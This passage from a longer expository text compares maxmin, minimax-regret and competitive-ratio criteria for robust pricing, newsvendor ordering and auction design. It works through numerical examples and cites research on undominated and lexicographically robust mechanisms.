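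Minimizing regret need not lead to higher prices than maxmin does, or than a seller who is sure of the distribution would charge. In *Robust monopoly pricing*, Bergemann and Schlag (2011) study a seller who knows only that the true distribution is close to a given one. Under both maxmin and minimax regret, she charges less than she would if she were sure of the given distribution.

### Regret for the newsvendor

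Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, describe regret as a way to avoid the extremes of planning for the worst or the best demand. In the standard treatment, *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, Perakis and Roels (2008) derive order quantities for shops that know, for instance, the mean of demand, its variance, or that it has a single peak. They measure regret against the profit of a shop that acts optimally.

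The contrast with Scarf is sharpest when the shop knows only the mean $\mu$. A maxmin shop then orders nothing. A shop that minimises regret has two dangers to balance when it orders $Q$ units. Demand may almost always be zero, in which case an informed shop orders nothing and the regret is $cQ$. Or demand may be either 0 or some $z$ above $Q$, in which case an informed shop orders $z$ and earns $p\mu-cz$. The difference between the two profits is largest at $z=\sqrt{p\mu Q/c}$, where it equals

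$$\big(\sqrt{p\mu}-\sqrt{cQ}\big)^2 .$$

The two regrets are equal at $Q=p\mu/(4c)$, and this is the best order if the price is at least twice the cost. The shop from the earlier example, with a cost of 4, a price of 10 and mean demand of 100, orders 62.5 units, and its regret is at most 250.

Now let this shop also know that the standard deviation is 30. Scarf's order was 106.1. The worst markets for regret again have two levels of demand, and balancing them gives an order of about 104.8:

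| Order | Guaranteed profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 106.1 (Scarf) | 453.0 | 48.4 |
| 104.8 (least regret) | 452.9 | 44.5 |

When two moments are known, it hardly matters whether the shop uses maxmin or regret. If only one is known, the shop closes under maxmin but stocks 62 papers under regret, which most shopkeepers would find more sensible.

Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013), in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, call both rules conservative. They instead order for the demand distribution that is most likely in the sense of maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds the least information to the known moments. This again plans for a single distribution, but the choice is less arbitrary than assuming a normal distribution out of habit.

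### The share of an informed seller's revenue

Regret is an amount of money, so the markets where the seller can lose most dominate it, while the competitive ratio treats small and large markets alike. Hartline shows the difference for a seller who knows only the range of values. If values lie between 0.1 and 1, the seller can collect the same share $\rho$ of every buyer's value by charging 0.1 with probability $\rho$ and drawing each higher price $p$ with density $\rho/p$. The probabilities must sum to 1, so $\rho(1+\ln10)=1$ and $\rho$ is about 0.303.

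| Criterion | Guaranteed revenue | Smallest share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guarantee | 0.100 | 10% | 0.900 |
| Least regret | 0 | 0% | 0.368 |
| Highest share | 0.030 | 30% | 0.697 |

Hartline prefers the ratio when the scale of the market is unknown, and compares a mechanism that needs no market research to an estate agent or online marketplace that takes a percentage. But the ratio also needs a positive lower bound on values, because $\rho$ falls to zero as that bound does.

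Moments provide that help. When the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, Azar and Micali's fixed price for a known mean and variance guarantees revenue of 0.25. No seller can earn more than the mean on average, so they could promise 25% of an informed seller's revenue. van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2025), in *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing*, point out that this understates the share because the numerator and denominator come from different markets. The price earns only 0.25 when half the buyers value the good at just under 0.5 and half at 1.5. An informed seller would earn 0.75 in that market, so the share is a third.

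Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2023) were among the first to find the exact answer for fixed prices. Let $x$ be the distance of the price below the mean, as before, and let $z=\mu+\sigma^2/x$ be the upper value in the worst market. An informed seller would either sell to everyone at just under $p$ or charge $z$. The seller's share is therefore the smaller of her chance of a sale, $x^2/(x^2+\sigma^2)$, and $p/z$. The two are equal when

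$$x^3+2\sigma^2x-\sigma^2\mu=0 .$$

In the example, raising the price from 0.5 to about 0.61 increases the guaranteed share from 33% to 37% but lowers the guaranteed revenue from 0.25 to 0.229. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) notes that a price at or above the mean guarantees no share.

Van Eck and colleagues extended this to sellers who also know the highest possible value, and to other measures of spread. They found that for any fixed price the worst market is the same under the maxmin and ratio criteria, even though the ratio also accounts for the informed seller's lower revenue in a bad market. With a ceiling on values, the best price rises again when the variance is large, and the best price under the ratio criterion is no longer always higher than under maxmin.

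### Shape assumptions and auctions

The seller can get much higher shares if it can assume something about the shape of the distribution. Azar, Daskalakis, Micali and Weinberg (2013) assumed that the seller knows a quantile, such as the median, and that the distribution either is regular, meaning that Myerson's virtual value increases, or has an increasing failure rate. For one buyer and a regular distribution, charging the median earns at least half of what an informed seller earns. This is because revenue is then a concave function of the probability of a sale, and the value of a nonnegative concave function on [0, 1] at the midpoint is at least half its maximum.

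Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Pricing with an Informed Buyer*, computed the best guaranteed revenue shares for distributions with an increasing failure rate. For a seller who knows the mean, the best price is 0.823 times the mean, which guarantees 77.1% of an informed seller's revenue. In the running example's uniform market, this price earns 97% of that revenue.

They also show that the seller need not know the mean if the buyer does. Suppose she has one past sale price or outside appraisal, drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. She keeps it secret and offers the good for 0.823 times that figure. A buyer who has to decide before seeing the figure compares the good's value with the average payment, which is 0.823 times the mean. With other payment rules of this kind, she can secure about 79%. The method suits an heir selling a painting to a dealer, but the dealer has to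 accept a price that may turn out to be above the painting's value.

The choice of benchmark matters even more for auctions. Neeman (2003) compared the ascending auction's revenue with the highest bidder's average value, which is more than any mechanism can normally collect. With 12 bidders whose values are not negatively correlated and average at least 60% of the maximum possible value, the auction earns more than 80% of that benchmark without a reserve. This bound is nearly tight. If each value is independently 0.564 with probability 11/12 and 1 otherwise, the auction earns 0.679 and the highest value averages 0.846, a ratio of about 80%.

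Hartline's benchmark is the revenue of the best auction for a known distribution. With $n$ bidders whose values are independent draws from one regular distribution, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least $1-1/n$ of this benchmark. The guarantee can fail without regularity. For example, if two bidders each have a value of 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, the auction earns 0.0001 without a reserve and 0.0199 with a reserve of 1.

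### Three random prices for the same seller

The seller in the running example knows that values lie between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5. Whether regret changes anything depends on the benchmark. It changes nothing when measured against the buyer's value, once the mean is known, as with several goods. From here on, regret is measured against what a seller who knows the distribution would earn. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2024) studied regret pricing with known moments.

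With a fixed price, maxmin and the ratio agree exactly. Both choose 0.293, which guarantees 29% of an informed seller's revenue. With random prices they part. To collect a share $\lambda$ in every market, the average payment $t(v)$ has to meet two conditions:

- Nature may put all the buyers at 0 or at one value $v$ above the mean. An informed seller charges $v$, so $t(v)$ must be at least $\lambda v$.
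- Nature may mix a value $v$ below the mean with a value of 1, and an informed seller may sell to everyone at $v$. This requires $t(v)\ge\lambda(4v-2v^2-1)$.

Payments that meet both conditions need a total probability of at least $2.004\,\lambda$, so the best share is 49.9%. The same steps with regret in place of the share give the middle row of this table.

| Random price chosen for | Lowest price | Guarantee | Largest regret | Smallest share | Revenue if uniform |
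|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guarantee | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.313 | 37% | 0.197 |
| Least regret | 0.354 | 0.120 | 0.235 | 34% | 0.219 |
| Highest share | 0.293 | 0.146 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.214 |

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, made this comparison for means from 0.1 to 0.9. They divided each score by the best possible score and reported the lowest result across the means. The maxmin price gets 58% on regret and 75% on the ratio. The price with the least regret gets 45% on the guarantee and 44% on the ratio, mainly because it avoids low prices.

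All three criteria fit into one formula, the largest value over the ambiguity set of

$$\lambda\times(\text{informed revenue})-(\text{own revenue}).$$

Maxmin minimises this expression with $\lambda=0$, and minimax regret minimises it with $\lambda=1$. The best competitive ratio is the highest $\lambda$ at which the seller can keep the expression from being positive. For each $\lambda$ the problem is a linear program, so Anunrojwong and colleagues could also search for a price that does well on all three criteria at once. For every mean they tried, some random price scores at least 92% on each criterion. In the running example, that means a guarantee of at least about 0.172, a regret of at most 0.255 and a share of at least 46%. If the seller also knows the variance, the figure drops to 86%, because the extra information raises the scores she is compared with.

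These results make the dispute over which criterion to use much less important. A seller who can't decide can choose a compromise that loses at most 8% on any criterion, at least when she knows the mean.

### When several mechanisms share the best guarantee

Another criticism of maxmin is that it may not select a single mechanism. Two mechanisms can have the same guarantee even though one dominates the other, earning at least as much in every market the seller considers possible and more in at least one.

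Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, give an example with two bidders whose values are uniform and a seller who doesn't know how the values are related. The best second-price auction draws its reserve evenly between 0 and 0.75 and guarantees 0.375. Suppose both bidders value the object at 0.3. The auction then sells only 40% of the time and earns 0.12. The seller could instead give each of the tied bidders a 40% chance of buying at 0.3, which doubles her revenue and gives nobody a reason to lie. When the tied values are high enough, she can give each bidder a chance of one half. If the two values are always equal, the change raises her revenue from 0.406 to 0.477. If they are never equal, it makes no difference, so the guarantee is still 0.375.

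The same repair improves Che's random reserve for two bidders whose values have a mean of 0.5. If both always value the object at 0.5, his auction earns 0.339 and the repaired one earns 0.5.

Börgers and colleagues prove that, when the seller knows only the range of values, every second-price auction with a random reserve is dominated, while one with a fixed reserve is not. With a single buyer, no mechanism dominates a posted price, whether fixed or random.

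Börgers (2017), in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, used a dominance argument against Chung and Ely's case for dominant-strategy auctions. He showed that the seller in their model, who doesn't know the bidders' beliefs, can do better by letting bidders bet with each other. Say one bidder thinks there is an 80% chance that a third bidder's value is high, and another thinks it is 20%. Each would stake 0.10 on being right, even if the winner gets back only 0.18 and the seller keeps 0.02. If the bidders' beliefs agree, nobody bets and the seller earns what she earned before.

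This doesn't contradict Chung and Ely, whose result is about the guarantee. The auction with bets has the same guarantee and earns more revenue under some beliefs, so the guarantee alone is a weak reason to choose the auction without bets.

### Breaking the ties

In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) breaks ties with a ranked list of beliefs. The designer compares mechanisms under her first belief, which covers only the worst cases. If two mechanisms do equally well, she turns to the second belief, and so on. If every possible case appears somewhere on the list, she never chooses a dominated mechanism. Kambhampati's strictest version also requires worse cases to come earlier, so the designer compares the lowest payoffs first, then the second-lowest, and so on.

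In a simple example, a seller who knows no moments can choose the quality $q$ of her product at a cost of $q^2/2$, and a buyer values each unit of quality at 1, 2 or 3. Every maxmin mechanism sells quality 1 to the buyer with value 1 for a profit of 0.5, but the terms for the other two values are largely open. The efficient qualities, which create the most value net of cost, are 1, 2 and 3, and give profits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the seller instead offers the middle buyer only quality 1, she can charge the top buyer more, and the profits are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Neither menu dominates the other. The strictest version of the maxmin criterion selects the efficient menu because its second-lowest profit is higher.

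In auctions, it also selects an efficient mechanism. The highest bidder always wins, and the auctioneer breaks ties evenly except at the highest possible value. As the gaps between possible values shrink, the payments approach those of a second-price auction without a reserve. Myerson's auction has a reserve, so it sometimes leaves the object unsold.

The result fails for public goods. Suppose ten people each value a bridge at either 1 or 0, and it costs a firm 5 to build. Building is efficient if at least six people want it. But if the firm follows this rule and all ten want the bridge, no single report affects the decision, so the firm can't charge anyone and loses 5. The mechanism that Kambhampati's criterion selects always builds if all ten want the bridge, but builds with probability 50% if nine do, 22% if eight do and 2% if six do. As the population grows and the cost per person stays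 the same, the probability tends to zero for any fixed share of supporters below 100%.

In these models, high types are profitable under an efficient rule for private goods, so a cautious designer worries first about low types. With the bridge, however, the firm is most at risk when everyone is keen to have it.

### What a defender of maxmin can say

The dominance argument is less damaging than it looks. As Börgers and colleagues note, a mechanism that dominates a maxmin mechanism is itself a maxmin mechanism, so the seller can switch to it without giving up the criterion. She can also break ties with her own best guess, like the designer in Dworczak and Pavan, cited by Kambhampati, who picks the mechanism that does best under her conjecture from those with the best guarantee. With known moments there may be no tie to break; for example, the random price for a known mean and highest value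 is unique.

The examples of dominance also depend on circumstances that a seller might reasonably ignore. Two bidders rarely have exactly the same value when values can be any amount, and few auction houses would want to run a betting market alongside the auction.

Regret and the ratio also have problems. Regret can reverse the ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose all buyers value a good at 0.4 or all value it at 1, and the seller may charge 0.4 or 0.6. The largest regrets are 0.2 and 0.4, so she prefers to charge 0.4. If she may also charge 1, the largest regrets from those two prices become 0.6 and 0.4, so she now prefers 0.6 to 0.4, although each price earns the same as before. A seller who knows only the highest possible value and minimises regret never charges less than 37% of it, so doubling a cautious estimate of that maximum doubles all her prices. The ratio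 depends on what counts as zero. Hartline answers this criticism by setting zero at the status quo, in which there is no sale.

Both criteria also compare the seller with one who has information she lacks. If she has to cover a cost of 0.15 per buyer in the running example, the maxmin price does so on average in every market, since it guarantees expected revenue of 0.187 per buyer. The price with the best share guarantees only 0.146 and the price with the least regret only 0.120. A guarantee of half of an unknown amount doesn't ensure that she covers the cost.
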